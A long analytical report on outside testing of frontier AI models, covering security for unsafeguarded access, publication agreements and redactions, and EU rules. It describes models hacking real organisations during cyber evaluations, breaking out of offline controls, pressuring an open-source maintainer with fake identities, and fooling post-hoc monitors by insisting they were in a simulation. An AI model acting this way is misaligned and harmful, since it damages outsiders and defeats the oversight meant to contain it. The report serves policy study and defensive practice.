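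Earlier testing has drawbacks too. The first capable checkpoint may differ greatly from the final model, and each outside tester given access increases the risk of a leak. METR acknowledges that openness can conflict with security and that keeping a model secret offers some protection. The risk of leaks is a reason to limit who tests early checkpoints and how they connect to them, but it is a weaker reason to delay testing until launch, because the developer's own staff and agents may already be using the model every day.

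## Security conditions for testing without safeguards

A leak can do more damage when testers work with the safeguards off. An API key is a password that lets software send requests on the owner's account. Someone who steals an ordinary key can run up a large bill, but the developer's filters and the model's refusal training still limit what they can get from the model. With a key to a helpful-only model that has no filters, the thief could also get help with hacking or biological weapons. If the tester's stored transcripts leak, they may also reveal an unreleased product. Even if nothing leaks, a model with tools and an internet connection can harm outsiders during the test.

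### A stolen key and an exposed database

METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems. In March 2026, a researcher with no access to sensitive models was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the app switched off its login check, and an attacker took a key for public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

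METR was slow to notice because its evaluations use huge numbers of tokens and often produce strange errors. It also wasn't paying for the tokens and couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. The attacker used an average of about $1,200 worth of tokens an hour. At that rate, the $500 monthly cap on Anthropic's lowest tier would have stopped them within half an hour.

In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff. At the time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished data. The viewer's database should have held only data from public models, but METR had accidentally included some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it. While it investigated, METR turned off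 nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data.

METR treats a key as sensitive if it gives access to an unreleased model, hidden reasoning or a model without its production safeguards. It keeps these keys separate from those for public models, and the March attacker reached only the public-model keys. The May exposure is less reassuring because sensitive outputs had already got past this separation before anyone attacked it.

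### The tests that reached real systems

In summer 2026, three disclosures described models attacking real targets during external cybersecurity tests. Two involved Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests for AI developers.

| | Anthropic, 30 July | AISI, 4 August | OpenAI, 4 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI models |
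| Test environment | Irregular's | AISI's | Irregular's |
| Safeguards | No classifiers or monitoring; safety training left in place | Cyber classifiers off | "Reduced safeguards" |
| Internet connection | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
| Reported extent | 3 organisations, in 6 runs | 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 runs | A real website |

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which required them to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models did have internet access, and neither company noticed.

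OpenAI's case was similar. The company said the fictional target in one test happened to share its name with a real domain (quoted in Willison, 2026). A source told Axios that the companies hadn't fully agreed on the test procedures and safeguards (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

Anthropic's models were not helpful-only versions, but their safety training alone did not prevent the attacks. Anthropic later found that the cyber classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. A customer sending the same tasks to Claude Fable 5's public endpoint would probably have seen a block instead of an intrusion.

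AISI had opened the connection so that its agents could download tools and work more like real attackers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge by seven models. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not detect it until 28 July, when it noticed unusual network traffic. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour.

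Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI's figures imply that these came from 9 of its 43 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol's two came from 1 of its 35. If the runs were independent, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (Fisher's test, *p* = 0.02). But one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The open internet connection, which also put outsiders at risk, therefore allowed one run to cause misbehaviour in others, and this makes the comparison between the models much weaker.

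Anthropic's six runs came from a review of 141,006 runs, but that proportion isn't a rate of misbehaviour, because most of the runs probably had no open connection and so gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone real. The review also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

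In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the earliest incident known at the time had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident went undetected for more than six months.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they thought the real systems were part of the simulation. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and reasoned in a biased way. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fixing the network would have prevented the attacks without correcting the behaviour that led to them.

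OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal evaluations that also ran with reduced safeguards. The models got around controls meant to keep them offline. No outside tester was running the evaluations, so restricting outside access would not have prevented the attack.

### What testers now have to do

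Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing transcripts. By 31 August, it had resumed both internal and external ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out conditions for organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- They run cyber tests in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model's API. They check the isolation before every evaluation and keep the API key outside the sandbox.
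- Before the evaluation, they have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, without internet access and under close human supervision.
- They confirm that the task has a solution, because agents are more likely to go out of bounds when it doesn't.
- They state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt. These have to be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not claims that the model has no access.
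- They monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the run. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Anthropic may allow internet access if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop out-of-bounds actions. The conditions cover cyber tests that partners run with their own software, but not customers' use of models with safeguards. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. It first described the conditions as practices it had asked testers to commit to, and later as requirements.

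Each condition matches something that went wrong in July. The models were falsely told that the internet was unavailable, which gave them a reason to treat real systems as simulated. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

AISI is making similar changes. It now requires a specific reason for giving a model internet access in a cyber test, and it is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. It ran its September test of GPT-6 Astra entirely inside a simulation.

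Collab365's *OpenAI tightens controls after third-party cyber evaluation incidents* reported that OpenAI was revising how high-risk tests handle scope, isolation, credentials, monitoring, stopping and escalation. According to Axios, OpenAI was also preparing a white paper with Irregular on containing models during tests. For its own research, OpenAI began requiring stronger isolation wherever models' code runs, and said that meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays". A small testing organisation would probably find similar standards even harder to meet.

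### How the protections affect the test

Under the new conditions, Anthropic wants testers to spend a long time on trial escapes before an evaluation of hundreds or thousands of runs. A tester with one week before launch would have to take that time from the evaluation.

Live monitoring also leaves some results unknown. If a monitor had ended Mythos 5's nine problem runs as soon as the model went out of bounds, AISI couldn't have known whether it would have solved the challenge by permitted means. The model's success rate would then have been uncertain by up to 21 percentage points. Testers should report stopped runs separately, as they should with refusals.

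A tester who sees only summaries of a model's reasoning can't fully meet Anthropic's condition that the reasoning be monitored, so the stricter security rule is also a reason to give testers deeper access. But reading the reasoning is not always enough. Anthropic found in tests that monitors reviewing the reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour.

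Irregular argues that a realistic test of hacking skill needs internet access, according to Security Arsenal's *AI Sandbox Escapes at Irregular* (2026). That is a reasonable point about capability, since real attackers can look things up and download tools. Testers who cut off internet access can load tools into the sandbox beforehand, but the agent then has only what they thought to include.

A live internet connection may add little to a study of propensity. Mythos 5 reached the real internet and still insisted that it was in a simulation. If a model treats a real environment as simulated, its behaviour there may predict its behaviour in ordinary use no better than a good simulation would.

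### Codenames, site visits and enclaves

Other arrangements protect information about the model. METR sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model can generate or read its outputs. They also work from a private copy of METR's agent software and analysis code. New staff practise answering awkward questions, because even denying that METR has access to one model can help someone work out which models it can access.

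These rules limit the damage from a careless remark or a stolen laptop, but they also mean fewer colleagues can check the work. For example, a researcher outside the group can't help check failed runs for faulty tasks. METR also tells its staff to base comments about developers only on public information, in addition to any secrecy a contract requires.

A developer can instead have testers come to its offices. Willison quoted METR's statement that its team worked at OpenAI for six days to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Site visits suit the study of existing records, because the files can stay on the developer's systems. They suit long agent tests such as Zero Energy less well, because a single run can take more than a day. METR has eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate the incidents at Anthropic, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

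*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists further protections. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published the paper in May with support from Google, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. For testers who need a model's weights, it suggests secure enclaves (protected hardware that keeps data unreadable to the rest of the machine) and environments from which nobody can export files. Other measures include screening staff, logging sessions and making credentials expire automatically.

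In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Such a leak would be much harder if testers worked inside a locked environment from which they couldn't copy the weights. But they would have to bring their tools inside, and if they couldn't take raw results out, other people would have difficulty checking their conclusions.

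Hurel and colleagues also rate the security risks of different types of access. They rate changing a model's internals highest, and sending prompts and reading answers among the lowest overall. Testers send prompts to both a public endpoint and a helpful-only model with its filters off, and the ratings don't separate the two. METR's system is the better guide here because it treats access without safeguards as sensitive even when the model is public. Hurel and colleagues also focus on what people do with access and largely set aside misbehaviour by the model itself, which became the most visible problem two months after their paper.

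### Whether the risks justify narrower access

There is a good case for giving only a few testers access without safeguards. Each additional organisation is another target, and attackers have already gone after METR, perhaps for this kind of access. If each tester had a 2% chance of losing a sensitive key each year, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be about 10% with 5 testers and 33% with 20. Any harm may also affect people who had nothing to do with the test. In one of Anthropic's incidents, 15 real systems ran malicious software that Mythos 5 had published.

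Hurel and colleagues reply that developers should match the protections to the type of access instead of imposing blanket restrictions. The 2026 incidents mostly support this view. The models in Irregular's tests got out through connections that should have been closed, and AISI had chosen to leave its connection open. Isolated networks and live monitoring address those causes, whereas giving a badly isolated test to fewer organisations would only make accidents less frequent. OpenAI's internal tests also show that keeping tests inside the company doesn't make them safe.

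Some of the protections depend on the developer. METR couldn't set a spending limit on its stolen key because the option didn't exist. Automatic expiry would have helped less in that case, since the attacker also had lasting access to the server and might have taken the replacement key.

Testers can have deep access and still maintain strict security. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June. METR suffered both security incidents in the same period, but believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. However, METR has money for security staff and outside consultants, and it still exposed some sensitive outputs by mistake. A university group might need the developer to host most of the test in order to protect a helpful-only model.

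The right restrictions also depend on the task. A helpful-only model that answers biology questions in text, with no tools, can't attack a website during the test, so the main risks are stolen keys and leaked answers. An agent with hacking tools needs an isolated network as well, even if its refusal training is still in place.

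## Agreements between developers and testers, and the right to publish

A developer that gives a tester an unreleased model or its raw reasoning usually wants some say over what the tester publishes. METR tested OpenAI's models under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep confidential information secret. Such agreements differ mainly in what the developer can keep out of the published report and whether readers will know that it kept something out.

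### Who can stop what

| Arrangement | What the developer can keep out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the full text | Anything, including the conclusions | SecureBio's review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report |
| Review for confidential information | Non-public facts, and conclusions that would reveal them | METR's informal understanding with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Redactions the tester can dispute in public | Non-public facts in agreed categories | METR's work inside Anthropic since October 2026 |
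| No agreement | Nothing | METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models |

A developer that reviews a report only for confidential information can still weaken it. If the developer removes an important piece of evidence and the contract doesn't let the tester mention the cut, readers will think the tester had less evidence than it did. A right to dispute redactions in public lets the tester tell readers that something is missing, although it doesn't restore the evidence.

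A tester without an agreement can publish anything but has only public access to the model. METR last published an evaluation of this kind in June 2025.

### METR's notes on its own independence

METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) open with the same note. METR did both evaluations under a standard NDA, and because they involved sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". If the note is read literally, both reports belong in the table's top row.

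In a footnote to the Sol report, METR describes a milder practice. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report for confidential information and intellectual property, but would not approve or reject conclusions about safety or risk. METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

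That right could have covered the most important parts of the report. METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol fell short of the "Critical" threshold, and its reassurance about OpenAI's ability to catch dangerous misalignment relied partly on incidents OpenAI had reported. OpenAI could have blocked both conclusions unless it had already made this information public.

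Both conclusions favoured OpenAI, so it had little reason to block them. METR also published Sol's high rate of cheating, which is some evidence that OpenAI kept to the understanding. A harder test would be a finding that a model was too dangerous to release, based on documents that only OpenAI had. METR would then have to rely on an informal understanding against a written contract.

An NDA can also allow a tester to publish a conclusion but prevent readers from checking it. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR lists five assumptions behind its risk assessment and summarises what OpenAI told it about each. For example, OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR did not verify these statements and assumed they were true. METR also gives a 20-hour upper limit for the time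 horizon of models in the following six months. About the assumptions behind this limit, it discloses only that OpenAI shared related confidential information, so readers can't judge whether that information supports the limit.

METR warns that the public should not rely on its Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It still considers the work an excellent step forward, and it supports trying out outside evaluation methods before anyone sets up a formal oversight relationship. This position is reasonable for a research group, but it makes "METR evaluated this model" a weaker assurance than a reader might assume.

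### A report on four companies without their approval

METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. The report studied whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.

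The process separated the companies' control over their secrets from control over METR's conclusions:

1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company approved the non-public information about itself that METR could disclose.
3. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

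METR acknowledged weaknesses in this process. A company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved information for the public report. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so the companies removed some interesting supporting details without notice to readers.

The working relationships affected METR's own choices too. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". If METR was stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, the report would favour the companies slightly, even if each omission was reasonable.

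### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR also reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little danger. These reviews are narrower than an independent assessment because Anthropic chooses the argument and most of the evidence. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and also reviewed the redactions in the public version.

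In May 2026, METR published a much more critical review. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Its main objections were:

- Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and problematic framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.
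- Anthropic counted one missing answer as a negative answer.
- Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it fully automated it.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published reviews of both the original argument and the expected changes. It recommended the review of the original. The updated review alone would have shown much less clearly how weak Anthropic's first argument was.

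This is good evidence that a tester can criticise a company that gives it access. However, METR accepted that the risk was very low, so the review gave Anthropic no reason to delay or withdraw a model. Anthropic's argument also relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### The promises and negotiations of autumn 2026

In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of employee-level access, and within days OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

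That month, evaluators published an open letter with their own minimum conditions. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers had signed it by mid-October, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI.

Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (25 September 2026) that it was too early to focus on "verifying" and "auditing". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. If experts disagree about how to interpret the evidence, a trusted evaluator's verdict isn't enough, and other people need to see the evidence themselves. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views.

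*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 13 October 2026) described private negotiations that did not match the public promises. Two unnamed people said both companies had sought strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators work and preventing evaluators from working inside two companies at once. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

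Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, it had made clear that they controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, but that it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major cuts.

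These replies don't fully contradict the sources. Anthropic's reply mainly concerned the current talks, which could have changed since 5 October. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full texts, but a company that can remove evidence from a report still has significant control over it. Reuters also saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

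The report on the Hugging Face attack shows how a developer can influence a text even without a veto over it. METR wrote it with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They had planned to be at OpenAI for two days but spent six there, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they said their decisions had considered the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident.

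METR published its own proposal on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* sets out three subjects that it wants to study inside companies:

- a company's internal incidents, and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment
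- whether agents used inside the company could get away with serious harm
- how much AI is speeding up the company's improvement of its models

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced a tiered system the next day. The table follows Reuters' description in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
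| 1 | What a narrow investigation needs | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what Anthropic removed. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the redactions can cover categories including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

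Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but Anthropic can choose and dismiss its inspectors, which a bank can't do.

SecureBio's terms are much stricter. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards.

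METR's older agreements with Anthropic also remained in force for a while. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed on 20 October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. A reader who knows only that METR has tier 3 rights could mistakenly assume that those rights covered this review.

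### METR's November reports on Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the results of its study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The work had begun before the tier system, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative. It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

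The cuts affected the parts of the study that outsiders would most want to check. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* pointed out that METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Someone who expects a shortage of computing power to slow progress therefore can't find out how METR dealt with that possibility. METR conceded, in a summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprinted in German, that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Cotra had described this problem six weeks earlier.

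A shorter document from the same day shows how useful it can be for an outsider to see a private version of a report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private text, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would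 have told readers more.

Anthropic's public statement accurately described its central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean the figure was comfortably below 2, when Anthropic itself wasn't sure. METR could correct this impression only because it had read the private version and could publish the comparison.

### OpenAI's agreements and the dismissed researchers

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The details below come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length.

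| Assessor | What it will study | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence behind Apollo's conclusions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
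| Goodfire | What happens inside the models | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for two weeks, Apollo could use logs to establish this. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it makes an employee's account hard to use when OpenAI holds the only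 other evidence.

OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that the leading developers signed in September. thezvi finds this plausible but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. They are short pilots in which the assessors can speak only to certain people and have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He welcomes the choice of assessors, although he thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

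Three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack were more critical. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, and thezvi leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. The researchers saw the new agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and said the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements to their access in the week he left. He had asked his colleagues why, since Altman had already publicly committed to much more.

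If the researchers did share information they had no right to share, OpenAI had an ordinary reason to dismiss them. The dismissals could still make other employees more cautious with outsiders, as thezvi argues, especially if they aren't sure what they are allowed to say. The private interviews METR requested would help only if employees knew they could answer candidly without losing their jobs.

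### How accurate reports can produce a misleading record

Suppose developers arrange 100 tests and 20 of them find a serious problem. If the developers block half of those 20 reports, the public sees 90 reports, of which only 10, or 11%, describe a serious problem. All 90 may be accurate. If *u* is the share of tests with serious findings and *b* is the share of those that developers block, then:

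share of serious findings in the published record = *u*(1 − *b*) / (1 − *ub*)

Readers can allow for the ten missing reports only if they know that 100 tests took place. The share of tests that found a serious problem is then between 10%, if all ten missing reports are reassuring, and 20%, if all ten are serious. Refusals leave the same kind of range around a benchmark score.

A developer's right to block unfavorable reports doesn't necessarily make a reassuring report less reliable. Suppose 20% of models have a serious problem, and a test finds it 80% of the time with no false alarms. After a reassuring report, the chance of a problem falls to about 5%, whether or not the developer has that right. But if developers can get testers to soften half of the unfavorable reports until they sound reassuring, the chance falls only to about 13%.

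A missing report can also be informative. Suppose that, in the same example, the developer blocks every bad report and one in ten of the others never appears for innocent reasons. A reader who knows that a test took place but sees no report should put the chance of a problem at about 67%. If the developer blocked nothing and one in ten reports of either kind went missing for innocent reasons, the chance would still be 20%. Under METR's silent-exit rule, readers couldn't make this inference because they wouldn't know that the company had taken part.

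Bias can also come from who gets invited and which models they can test. METR lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. It produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, and all 12 cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The list contains no report on a Google, Meta or xAI model. The record therefore contains much more about OpenAI and Anthropic, but this isn't evidence that the other companies' models are safer or more dangerous. The record also omits tests that never happened, such as the one AISI would have run on Claude Mythos 5.1 if Anthropic had allowed it.

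Developers also choose the evaluators, who know that they could lose their access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that this gives companies leverage over what evaluators report. The main evidence against a strong effect is that Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access five months after METR's critical review. However, METR is unusually well known and well funded, and dropping it would have attracted attention. If a small group lost its access after a critical report, the public might never find out.

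Delay can limit a report's influence even when the report is accurate. METR's view that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold became public 113 days later, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. The delay may have been necessary for a careful study, but people who wanted to argue for a slower release in September couldn't use the finding.

### The developers' case for review

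Developers argue that some evidence about risk would help their competitors if it became public. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the November redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said Anthropic was still weighing their benefits and drawbacks.

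Anthropic's safety argument for removing evidence is serious, because a report on dangerous acceleration would defeat its purpose if it caused more acceleration. But outsiders can't tell how much of the removed evidence would have helped a competitor. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make the same cuts, so the safety argument doesn't show that each one was necessary.

Developer review can also make a report more accurate, since a tester may misread internal data or miss a change in how a company collected it. Jurkovic and colleagues improved part of their methodology after feedback from Anthropic. But developers can correct errors just by commenting on a draft. METR gave the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report time to do this without giving them a right to approve the text.

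Anthropic says it approves reports by new evaluators because they are still learning how its models work. That reason is more convincing for an evaluator's first report than for later ones. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, so it is harder to explain by inexperience alone why SecureBio needed approval.

Developers would probably share much less if their secrets had no protection. METR itself considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures. The November study would hardly have been possible without such an agreement.

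The hardest cases involve information that is both a trade secret and important evidence about risk. Another outside group could read the removed evidence under the same secrecy rules and publish whether it reaches the same conclusion. Competitors would learn very little, and the public would no longer have to rely on a single evaluator's judgement.

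## Laws and standards on tester access

Developers granted most of the access described so far through contracts they negotiated privately with each tester. A few laws, codes and voluntary standards also deal with access, and the EU's rules are the most detailed.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires before release

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" (roughly, models that are among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how these companies can meet those duties. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and providers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act (*Overview of the Code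 of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Signatories commit to a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. As part of this, qualified outside evaluators have to test the model, with two exceptions:

- **The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model.** It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must have no other reason to think the risk is materially greater.
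- **The developer couldn't appoint qualified evaluators.** It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception would cover many minor updates. A developer could abuse the second by offering so little time or access that good evaluators turn down the work. But the developer has to justify using either exception in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, so the office could object.

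Whether outside testing is compulsory depends on whether the developer has signed the Code. Signatories commit to outside testing unless an exception applies. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate very capable models, but its recital 114 mentions both internal and independent external testing, so a company that hasn't signed could argue that its own tests were enough. Press accounts differ on the point. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called outside testing of these models an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), while NPR described it as only a recommendation.

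### "Appropriate" access, and how long it should last

The Code requires "adequate" access for evaluators. This includes, "as appropriate", the model's activations, gradients, raw outputs such as token probabilities, and chains of thought. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, by one of three standards:

- **Best practice** means the methods that developers of such models accept as the best available at the time.
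- **The state of the art** is the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice.
- **More innovative processes** go beyond the state of the art.

The first definition is partly circular, because developers' own practices help set the standard. If they all gave testers one week, a week could come to look like accepted practice. A recital makes this harder to exploit, because in it signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. If Charnock and colleagues are right that their AL2 level matches the state of the art, testers of the most capable models should usually get grey-box access, which can include token probabilities.

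Evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". It is unclear whether "as appropriate" also applies here. The glossary supports the stricter reading, that it does not, because it defines "including" as introducing the minimum required. Even under that reading, a developer doesn't have to build a helpful-only version for the testers. If it has none, the version with the fewest mitigations may be the released model with its classifiers off, which can still refuse requests.

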